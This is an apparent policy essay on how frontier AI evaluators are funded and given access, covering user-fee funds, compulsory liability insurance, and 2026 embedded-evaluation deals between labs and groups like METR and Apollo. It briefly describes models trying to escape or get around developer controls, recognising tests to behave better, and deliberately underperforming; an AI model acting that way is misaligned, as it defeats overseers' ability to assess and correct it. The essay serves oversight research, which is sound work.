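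An application with clinical data cost $4.3 million that year, but a company owes the fee when it applies, whatever the FDA decides. The agency pools the money and aims to raise 80% of it from annual charges on medicines already approved, so it gains very little by approving any one drug. F in the inequality is therefore small for a single honest refusal.

The industry as a whole has more influence. The FDA's power to collect the fees expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and the current term ends on September 30, 2027. Before each renewal, the agency and the companies discuss what the money should pay for, and the FDA commits to timelines for its reviews. A slide in the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* says of these talks, "No discussion of policy." But review deadlines can still affect decisions, because a reviewer with less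 time may ask fewer questions.

Companies seem to have got the speed they wanted. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, credits the fees with largely ending the "drug lag" and says the United States is now routinely among the first countries to approve new medicines. But BIO wants Congress to renew the programme, and much else has changed since 1992, so the fees may not be the only cause.

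It is harder to tell whether the fees changed which drugs the FDA approved. Of the applications filed in the 2024 fiscal year, the agency approved 76% of priority ones and 68% of standard ones in the first round of review, according to preliminary FDA figures. Paying doesn't guarantee approval, but these rates can't show how many drugs the FDA would have approved without the fees. A fair test would compare similar drugs reviewed under different funding or deadlines.

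For AI, the renewal talks are the main worry, because developers who renegotiated a fund's budget every few years could ask for quick tests in return. A five-day limit would put every evaluator in the position SecureBio was in with OpenAI, even though no developer had chosen or paid its own examiner. The fund's rules could prevent this by fixing minimum test times before budget talks begin.

The drug programme also has a safeguard against companies' money replacing taxpayers'. The FDA may collect fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on drug reviews, about $288 million in the 2025 fiscal year. American Action Forum's *Primer* describes this kind of requirement as a way to keep public health a government responsibility. A similar rule could stop Congress from cutting CAISI's budget once an AI levy brought in money, but it wouldn't protect the staff from every cut. The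 FDA lost 3,500 positions, nearly a fifth of its workforce, in a broader government restructuring, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025).

### Could the payers still control the fund?

A voluntary fund could lose its largest contributors. On the figures above, Amazon would provide about 30% of the four companies' money. If it threatened to leave after a harsh report, the fund's managers might start sending it gentler evaluators, and q would rise. The managers would have less to fear if members had to pledge several years' money in advance, or if the fund kept a reserve. The FDA aims to hold 10 to 14 weeks' worth of fees, but an AI fund that depended on four companies would probably need at least a year's. A levy like New York's would protect the fund even better, because a developer can avoid it only by giving up the state's market.

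Adding other payers would also reduce each one's power. If banks, hospitals and other business customers provided half the money, the fund would lose 15% of its income instead of 30% if Amazon left. Of the alternatives to having developers pay, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving particular attention to payment by insurers or regulators, because they have more reason than a developer to want an accurate answer. It also says that a small levy could, in some cases, pay for a large expansion in auditing. But because there is so little evidence, it recommends more research rather than any particular arrangement.

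Rivals that pool their money may also run into antitrust law, which limits how competitors can cooperate. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent administrator would help. It would have to keep what it learned confidential, including the planned release dates it needs to schedule tests, which competitors would want to know. An evaluator left off the approved list might complain that all its potential clients had agreed to boycott it. Publishing the reasons for each rejection would make that charge easier to answer. A compulsory levy avoids much of the antitrust problem because the companies don't have to agree on anything.

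Fees, especially fixed ones, can also help large companies by keeping out small ones. Marty Makary, as FDA commissioner, said he wanted lower fees partly to reduce the barrier for small companies and individual inventors, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. A percentage fee is easier on small companies, and New York's threshold exempts smaller developers. The fund could still examine an exempt company's model if it looked dangerous, because a developer's fee wouldn't be payment for its own examination. Large developers would then be paying to check their smaller rivals and would probably object, as Meta and TikTok did in Europe, even though a 0.05% fee would be only $1 for every $2,000 they invest.

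The choice of who runs the fund is a bigger weakness than the formula. Developers have a lot to gain from influencing who sits on the board, and they employ many of the people qualified to sit on it. Even sensible rules could exclude critics. Koivula and Tlaie would require evaluators to have strong internal security and a track record of provoking models into misbehaviour. But developers help decide who can build a track record by granting or refusing access, and a large firm like Accenture might meet an expensive security standard more easily than a nonprofit with a dozen staff.

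Assigning evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would limit the board's power to pick friendly ones. This would help less in a specialised area such as biological weapons, where only two or three organisations might qualify and the board would still control the list. Having the government appoint the board would reduce the industry's influence, but a government can quickly remove people, as it did with CAISI's directors. Several bodies, such as the legislature, a scientific academy and consumer groups, could instead share the appointments and exclude anyone who recently worked for a developer.

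The fund could also publish how much work each evaluator received in the two years after a harsh report. If the harshest evaluators kept losing assignments even though their findings held up when others repeated the tests, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that developers' complaints were influencing how the fund assigned work.

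## Could insurers pay for honest analysis?

A common fund can protect a strict evaluator from an angry developer, but unlike an insurer, the fund loses no money if its evaluator misses a dangerous fault. Weil, who objects to developers choosing their own IVOs, proposed in July 2026 that the law require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, which pays people whom a company harms. Insurers would then need to know how dangerous the developers' models are.

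### How compulsory insurance would work

Weil's plan has five steps.

1. The government sets a minimum amount of cover, and each developer buys at least that much.
2. The insurer commissions an assessment before it agrees a price. It can use its own specialists or hire an evaluator, who then answers to the insurer.
3. The premium reflects the findings, including how much computing power the developer used in training, how the model did in safety tests and how widely people will use it. A developer whose systems are hard to examine pays extra for the uncertainty.
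4. The insurer keeps monitoring the developer while the policy runs, and can make further cover depend on fixing a fault.
5. A large change triggers a new assessment. Examples are a new frontier training run, the release of a model's weights, or abilities beyond those the insurer evaluated. Ordinary updates fall under the existing yearly policy.

Officials would check that insurers could pay their claims, as they do already, but would not have to judge the models.

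The inequality p × L > F applies to a paid examiner, who loses money only if somebody catches a false report. An insurer loses money when the accident happens, even if nobody proves that it ignored a warning. Suppose a fault has a 5% chance of causing $400 million of insured harm next year. An insurer that overlooks the fault to please the developer undercharges by the expected loss of $20 million, while an examiner that overlooks it keeps its $1 million fee and may never have to pay damages.

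An insurer that exaggerates the danger also loses, because a rival can offer a lower price. But competition can also reward underestimates. If three insurers honestly estimate a developer's yearly claims at $10 million, $20 million and $30 million, and the truth is $20 million, the developer will probably buy from the first. Unlike a credit rating agency, that insurer eventually loses money because of its error. If claims are rare, though, it may win business for years before it discovers that its estimate was too low.

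Cyber insurance is a discouraging example. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The insurers set shallow requirements and routinely reimbursed ransoms. An insurer can also protect itself by covering less, which is cheaper than examining clients closely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses from an average breach.

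### The law has to make developers liable first

A liability insurer pays only what the law makes its client pay. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, therefore argue that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause unless the companies are liable for those costs. If courts decided that a developer owes nothing when a criminal misuses its model, the developer's insurer would have no financial reason to test for misuse.

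Some proposals would settle this with strict liability, under which victims need not prove that the developer was careless. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers a model strict liability law for catastrophes. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance but cap what a developer could owe. A cap makes the risk easier to insure, but victims or taxpayers bear any losses above it.

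Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. Weil wants developers to keep bearing part of each loss. A law requiring insurance would also have to deal with "captives", subsidiaries that companies create to insure themselves. According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored this option. If a captive satisfied the legal requirement, the developer would own the insurer that examines it, and no outsider's money would have to be at risk.

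### What older insurers did

In 1894, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Electric wiring was new, and they were paying for the fires it caused. UL tested equipment and wrote standards, and its mark became an informal condition of getting insurance. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, yet UL has kept its reputation, which suggests that the source of funding doesn't by itself determine whether an evaluator can be trusted. Weil thinks this is because a faulty appliance mostly hurts the people who buy it, whereas frontier AI can hurt people who never bought it.

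Car insurance comes closer to protecting such outsiders. Nearly every American state requires drivers to insure against the harm they do to others, so insurers pay when a car hits a pedestrian. Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which publishes crash-test ratings and also rates how well cars avoid pedestrians. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and they attribute much of the improvement to design changes that the ratings prompted. Insurers also see enough crashes to check whether highly rated cars produce fewer claims, but nobody will have comparable data on AI catastrophes.

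The fire and car insurers had the advantage of not depending on the manufacturers whose products they tested, because their clients were property owners and drivers. Under Weil's plan, the insurer's client would be the developer under examination. In a closer copy of the IIHS, the insurers of banks, hospitals and other AI users would jointly fund a laboratory to test the models. Trout and colleagues recommend an industry research body modelled on the IIHS, though mainly to study failures that could spread across many AI agents at once.

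Boiler insurers did examine their own clients, through a system of inspections like the one the first TÜV built in Germany. This shows that an insurer can have an expert inspect a machine and make cover depend on repairs. But an AI model can change much faster between inspections than a boiler does, because its developer can update it within weeks.

Nuclear power is the main precedent for very large losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of an accident into three layers. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million. Reactor operators together cover about the next $13 billion, through charges they all pay after an accident at any one plant. The government backs the rest.

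The insurers had very little data, but according to Trout and colleagues, they estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which a later study found was roughly right. A government report of the time estimated one per 20,000. For a hundred reactors, the insurers' estimate implies a serious incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. The insurers employed engineers, inspected plants and had money at stake. This is encouraging evidence that insurers can judge a new technology before many accidents have happened, but the lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, and one good estimate doesn't show that insurers are usually right.

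Reactors are also easier to insure than AI models. CSIS points out that the United States has about a hundred reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, and that an accident happens in one place. A defect in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day, and insurers normally rely on most of their clients not having losses at the same time.

### A trillion-dollar loss

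Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

If the developer's policy pays at most $10 billion, the insurer's expected payout is

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year

The part of the premium that covers this risk therefore reflects only 1% of the harm. The table shows the same calculation for other limits.

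| Most that the policy pays | Expected payout per year | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300,000 | 0.03% |
| $10 billion | $10 million | 1% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | 10% |

The first row matches the most cover that OpenAI had reportedly been able to get by October 2025.

Suppose that better containment would halve the chance of the catastrophe and cost $50 million a year. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But it would reduce the expected payout on the $10 billion policy by only $5 million, so a developer that considered only its premium would refuse.

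The premium could be much higher than the expected payout, because the insurer needs access to $10 billion in case it has to pay the full claim. If investors wanted an extra 3% a year for putting that money at risk, that would add $300 million. This charge would depend mostly on the size of the policy rather than the chance of a payout. Halving the danger might therefore reduce the bill only from $310 million to $305 million, so the premium would give the developer little reason to become safer.

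Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect extreme risks, and that an insurer facing such a risk has no more at stake than a paid auditor. The plan includes several remedies.

A disclosure rule would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. This would help if an insurer hid a failed test, since somebody could later find the record. It would help much less with an optimistic estimate, which nobody could prove false. Liability would also mean little after a trillion-dollar catastrophe, because the insurer would probably be bankrupt.

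**Shared liability.** If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for it, every frontier developer would owe part of the cost, as nuclear reactor operators do. If five developers each owed up to $20 billion on top of the $10 billion policy, $110 billion would be available and the expected payments would rise to 11% of the harm. If all five carried the same risk, each would also expect to lose $80 million a year through its four rivals' mistakes, which would give it a good reason to want its rivals examined. But an AI catastrophe might wipe out much of the developers' market value just when they had to pay.

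After September 11, 2001, Congress agreed to share the cost of insuring against terrorism, with total payments capped at $100 billion a year. A similar government backstop for AI would compensate more victims, but it wouldn't by itself make developers more careful. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism scheme a subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. The government could charge developers for the protection, but then officials would have to estimate the risk themselves, and one of the plan's main attractions was that the government would need little expertise in AI.

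Weil also argues that many precautions reduce small and large losses alike. Better containment would help prevent both an attack like the one on Hugging Face and something much worse. This argument is persuasive for security and monitoring, but weaker for biological weapons. A model that can help design one may cause no small accidents first, so an insurer that tests for this ability would prevent few ordinary claims.

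In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes aiming the legal requirement to insure at catastrophes from the start. Trout argues that companies already lose customers when their products fail in ordinary ways, so insurers can add most where market pressure to be careful is weakest. Trout favours a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own, and would ban captives that serve a single company. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American reactor operators combined a mutual with peer inspections, and careful operators paid lower premiums. Serious incidents then fell sharply. An AI mutual would have more specialised knowledge than an ordinary insurer, but the developers would own it, so it would need the same safeguards against its members' influence as a common fund would.

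### The insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Most insurance against AI harm is unintentional. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from "silent" cover, meaning older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers haven't charged for this risk, and many don't know how much of it they carry. Nearly half of underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing AI agents.

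Insurers have begun to remove the silent cover. In January 2026, three standard clauses became available for excluding harm from generative AI from American general liability policies. By that summer, more than 60 insurance groups had asked to use AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, wrote an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a client could lose its cover merely because somebody accused it of using AI. Insurers may not use the exclusions that regulators approve, and AIG said it had no current plans to. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a lawyer who follows the filings said nobody would know how widely insurers had adopted the exclusions until clients renewed their policies.

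A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla offers up to $25 million per client. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also gives money to AVERI, offers up to $50 million. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025). To get insurance from AIUC, a client must first pass an audit against the company's own standard, AIUC-1, with outside tests every quarter.

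AIUC's method resembles Weil's plan, but its standard applies to businesses that build or use AI agents and sets no requirements for the developers of the underlying models. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a fault in an underlying model, because one fault could cause losses for too many clients at once. The market is therefore growing fastest around risks that frontier developers do not directly control.

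Frontier developers can't buy nearly enough cover. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of it, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a single copyright case. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry lacks the capacity to insure frontier model providers. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and reactors before there was a history of losses, and that a developer that can't afford its premium probably ought to slow down. That is reasonable if the premium reflects the danger. But if no insurer will sell the minimum cover at any price, a developer could have to stop because insurers lack capital, whatever its safety record.

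Insurers face the access problem too. According to an analysis that CSIS cites, they couldn't properly judge models whose release the developer had restricted, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Compulsory insurance would give insurers more leverage, because developers would need an insurer.

Many of the people describing this market have something to sell. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry think the warnings about silent cover are overblown and serve to promote new AI insurance policies. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, paid for the CSIS report, which recommends them. The report does describe the opposing view of two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect the AI insurance market to develop much as the cyber insurance market did.

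### Who would be able to read the analysis?

An insurer may want an accurate analysis for itself but still have good reasons to keep it secret. If it spends $5 million to discover that one developer is safer than it looks and then publishes the report, a rival could read it for free and offer that developer a lower price. Publishing a harsh report is even riskier, because victims could use it in court against the developer, and the insurer would pay the damages. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

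Insurers do publish findings when doing so lowers their claims. The IIHS publicises a car's poor rating because the manufacturer may then improve the car. In American anaesthesia, insurers shared confidential malpractice claims with the doctors' professional society, which used them to develop safety advice. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many people in the field credit the project with much of the decline. The insurers could publish the lessons without naming the doctors, but there are so few frontier AI developers that readers would often guess which one an anonymous report described.

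The public would learn little from a published premium alone. If one developer paid $50 million and another $80 million, the second might be more dangerous, or only larger or harder to examine. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a defined disaster happens. If the bonds were traded openly, anyone could see how investors' view of the risk changed. But the investors would know far less than the developer, so somebody would still have to pay for an assessment and show it to them.

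Weil's disclosure duty would be of little use to the public unless it covered the reasons behind the premium. But an insurer that has to disclose its reasons may write them vaguely if it expects them to be used in court. Trout and colleagues want governments to change liability and court rules so that companies and insurers have less reason to hide what they learn. For example, a law could require insurers to publish their assessments but limit how those assessments can be used in lawsuits. People harmed by a model might then lose the best evidence that its developer had known of the danger.

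## What must analysts be allowed to see and publish?

Whoever pays an analyst, the developer still controls access to its models, records and staff. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed terms with several outside evaluators that set what the evaluators could see and tell the public. These terms limit what any report can prove, even if the evaluators are honest.

### What each level of access can show

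Suppose a developer claims that its models don't try to escape its control. An analyst who can only send questions to the public model can test how it behaves in situations the analyst invents. If the model tries to escape in one of them, the claim is false, and anyone with an account can repeat the test. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the analyst may not have found a situation in which the model would try to escape, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

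The public model may also be the wrong one to test, because the incidents of 2026 began inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

A developer can also remove a model's safeguards for the test, as developers often do for CAISI, and let the analyst read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. OpenAI has given some testers both kinds of access, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the written reasoning may be the only sign that a model is deliberately underperforming.

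An analyst who can see unreleased models and internal documents can judge a company as well as its products. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers shared their most capable internal models and nonpublic information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR could therefore assess danger from models the public had never seen, without waiting for product launches. But METR could disclose nonpublic information only with the developers' approval.

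Training records can show when a model's bad behavior first appeared and whether the training rewarded it, so an analyst can judge whether the developer fixed the cause or only the symptom. Staff can add what nobody wrote down, such as whether people follow the official procedure when busy. "They help you find your blind spots," said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

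Partial access makes a clean result much less convincing. Suppose a developer's models tried to get around their controls ten times last year, and an analyst reads a random 5% of the records. The chance of finding at least one attempt is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If the analyst reads half the records, picked at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the ten attempts is 99.9%. But if the developer chooses which records to show and all ten attempts are in the rest, the chance is zero. A narrow assessment can therefore prove that a fault exists but can seldom rule one out.

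The rules on access are vague. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, is more specific about time and conflicts of interest. But an evaluator with no conflicts could spend the suggested 20 days with a public model and still learn nothing about how the company uses its unreleased models.

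### The case for working inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that evaluators can see more if they work in the developer's offices, and that this is safer because the company doesn't have to send sensitive records anywhere. Evaluators who find something odd can ask the engineer responsible and change their plans the same day. If there is an accident, people who already know the systems can start investigating at once, under terms both sides agreed to in advance.

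The first trials were useful but small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks examining Anthropic's oversight of its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had six days on site at OpenAI. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

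METR and Redwood each also sent one researcher to OpenAI for a separate review between July 21 and August 11. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the evaluators had no right to disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore couldn't know whether anything was missing.

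*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends much stronger terms:

- Evaluators see whatever employees doing similar risk work can see, and the developer gives a reason for each refusal.
- The assessment runs continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.
- The developer can redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and evaluators say whether a redaction affects their conclusions.
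- A named senior employee has to respond to the findings. Serious concerns that remain unresolved go to the board, and in time to a government body.

The paper acknowledges that this would take staff time on both sides and expose evaluators to secrets they don't need. It suggests that companies supervise evaluators, limit what they can take off site, and make them wait before taking certain other work. Waiting periods would hurt a field with so few specialists, because someone who had just learned to examine one developer couldn't immediately use that knowledge at another.

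### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic published its terms on October 15, and OpenAI announced four agreements on November 16. The table compares them. Dashes mark terms that press reports of the agreements do not specify.

| Agreement | Access | Scope | Duration | Payment | Redaction | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third tier: METR | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Risks, incidents and company practices | Ongoing | None, but free computing | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object publicly | Yes, without a veto |
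| Anthropic, second tier: no evaluator named | More than in the first tier | – | – | – | Same as the third tier | Yes, without approval |
| Anthropic, first tier: SecureBio | What Anthropic chooses to give | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | One review | – | Part of Anthropic's approval | Only with approval |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Four months | Offered | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable | Two reports |
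| OpenAI: METR | Models and records from one large training run | Misbehaviour in that run, and a separate review of monitoring | – | None, but free computing | Confidential information | Yes, after redaction |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models in training | Finding and fixing faults, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | – | Offered | Confidential information | Yes, after redaction |
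| OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | What those tests miss | – | Offered | Confidential information | Yes, after redaction |

"Offered" reflects OpenAI's general policy, published in 2025. The company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the results. The scope of OpenAI's four new agreements comes from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Anthropic's tiers come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

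Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic. They may not see customer data, legally protected communications or the design of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. If it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so without revealing the redacted material.

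Newer evaluators start in a lower tier while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills. This is a sensible precaution, but it has two drawbacks. Readers can't put much weight on a favourable report from the first tier, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one. Anthropic also decides who moves up, which adds to the pressure on evaluators not to annoy it.

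Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that big banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

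### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but Apollo accepted tighter restrictions than most employees work under. Its six researchers can talk only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, though they can suggest others. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

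Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment, and thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

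Some of the evaluators agree with the critics. Apollo said the terms fall short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and Transluce said its access was not "employee-like", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo is supposed to assess several claims, including one that OpenAI's models haven't tried to undermine their controls during internal use. Examining one part of one model's training might produce evidence against that claim, but it couldn't establish it.

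OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also points out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will have trouble checking whether OpenAI keeps that promise, since it can't see what OpenAI withholds.

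The critics are right about the pledge, but the terms are better than OpenAI's earlier ones. The contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025 required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything and to keep even the contract's terms confidential. A year later, Apollo can say publicly what it was not allowed to see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the deal. This right doesn't fill the gaps in Apollo's evidence, but readers will at least know about them.

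### Why developers hold things back

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why the company doesn't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as how the company trains its models and how much computing power it uses. Giving evaluators deep access is meant to solve this problem, because they can study this information and publish only their evidence and conclusions.

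But evaluators can also leak secrets. METR works with several competing developers, which is why Anthropic won't routinely show METR the design of its models. Anthropic says it will generally try to share even this if the question is important enough. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters, in the story NDTV carried, that the same information can be both crucial intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. For example, if a company discovered a much cheaper way to train dangerous abilities into a model, its rivals and its safety evaluators would both want to know how it worked.

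The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach internal data through an exposed part of its systems in May. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and researchers working with unreleased models refer to them only by codename. The six people at Anthropic can't share that work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

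These precautions are a good reason to let evaluators see more, but they don't solve the problem of publication, because rivals can read public reports too. If a developer has to restrict either what evaluators see or what they publish, restricting publication does less harm, as long as evaluators can disclose the restriction. An evaluator who has seen all the evidence can reach a sound conclusion, but one who has seen only a small part of it may be wrong without knowing, even with complete freedom to publish.

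### METR's report on Anthropic's research

METR's report of November 5, 2026 is the best example so far of deep access combined with heavy redaction. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, because rapid acceleration could produce dangerous abilities with little warning. The project began before the new embedded arrangement and was separate from it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

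METR estimated that Anthropic's pace in October 2026 was roughly double its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

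Outsiders could not have made this estimate from public information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models. METR's understanding of what might slow Anthropic down also changed several times as it received more detail, so a shorter visit might have ended with a view it later abandoned.

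Internal documents also let METR compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it told the public. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement left out most of this uncertainty, though it wasn't false.

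The interviews and staff polls were less useful for measuring speed. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz regrets, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that this included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers can see METR's low-confidence view that nothing obvious will stop progress over the next 12 months, but not the main reasons for it.

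METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. Its report includes a table of the important evidence, marking what METR could and couldn't discuss. METR says the table or the surrounding text covers every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though it had to describe some vaguely because a clear description would have revealed a secret. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces this part of the report in German.

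This method lets readers see which conclusions rest on hidden evidence and trust those conclusions less, but readers still can't check them. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it, so an equally honest team with the same access might have reached a different answer.

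Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

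The roadmap argument is strong for a training technique that a rival could copy, but weaker for a broad account of what might slow progress, which governments need in order to prepare. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because many of the redactions that would protect the public from a race would also protect the company from its competitors. No outsider can tell which reason led to a particular redaction. With its share sale approaching, the company had more reason than usual to guard its commercial secrets.

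### Protecting the people who talk

Evaluators who can interview staff learn little if the staff are afraid to speak. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaching confidentiality, but two of them say the reason was their contact with outside evaluators. One of those two, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, so talking to evaluators had been part of his job. He later called Altman's promise of employee-like access "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

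Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right without reading the messages and the rules. Both may be partly true, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling evaluators something they needed to know. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may have learned from them to say less.

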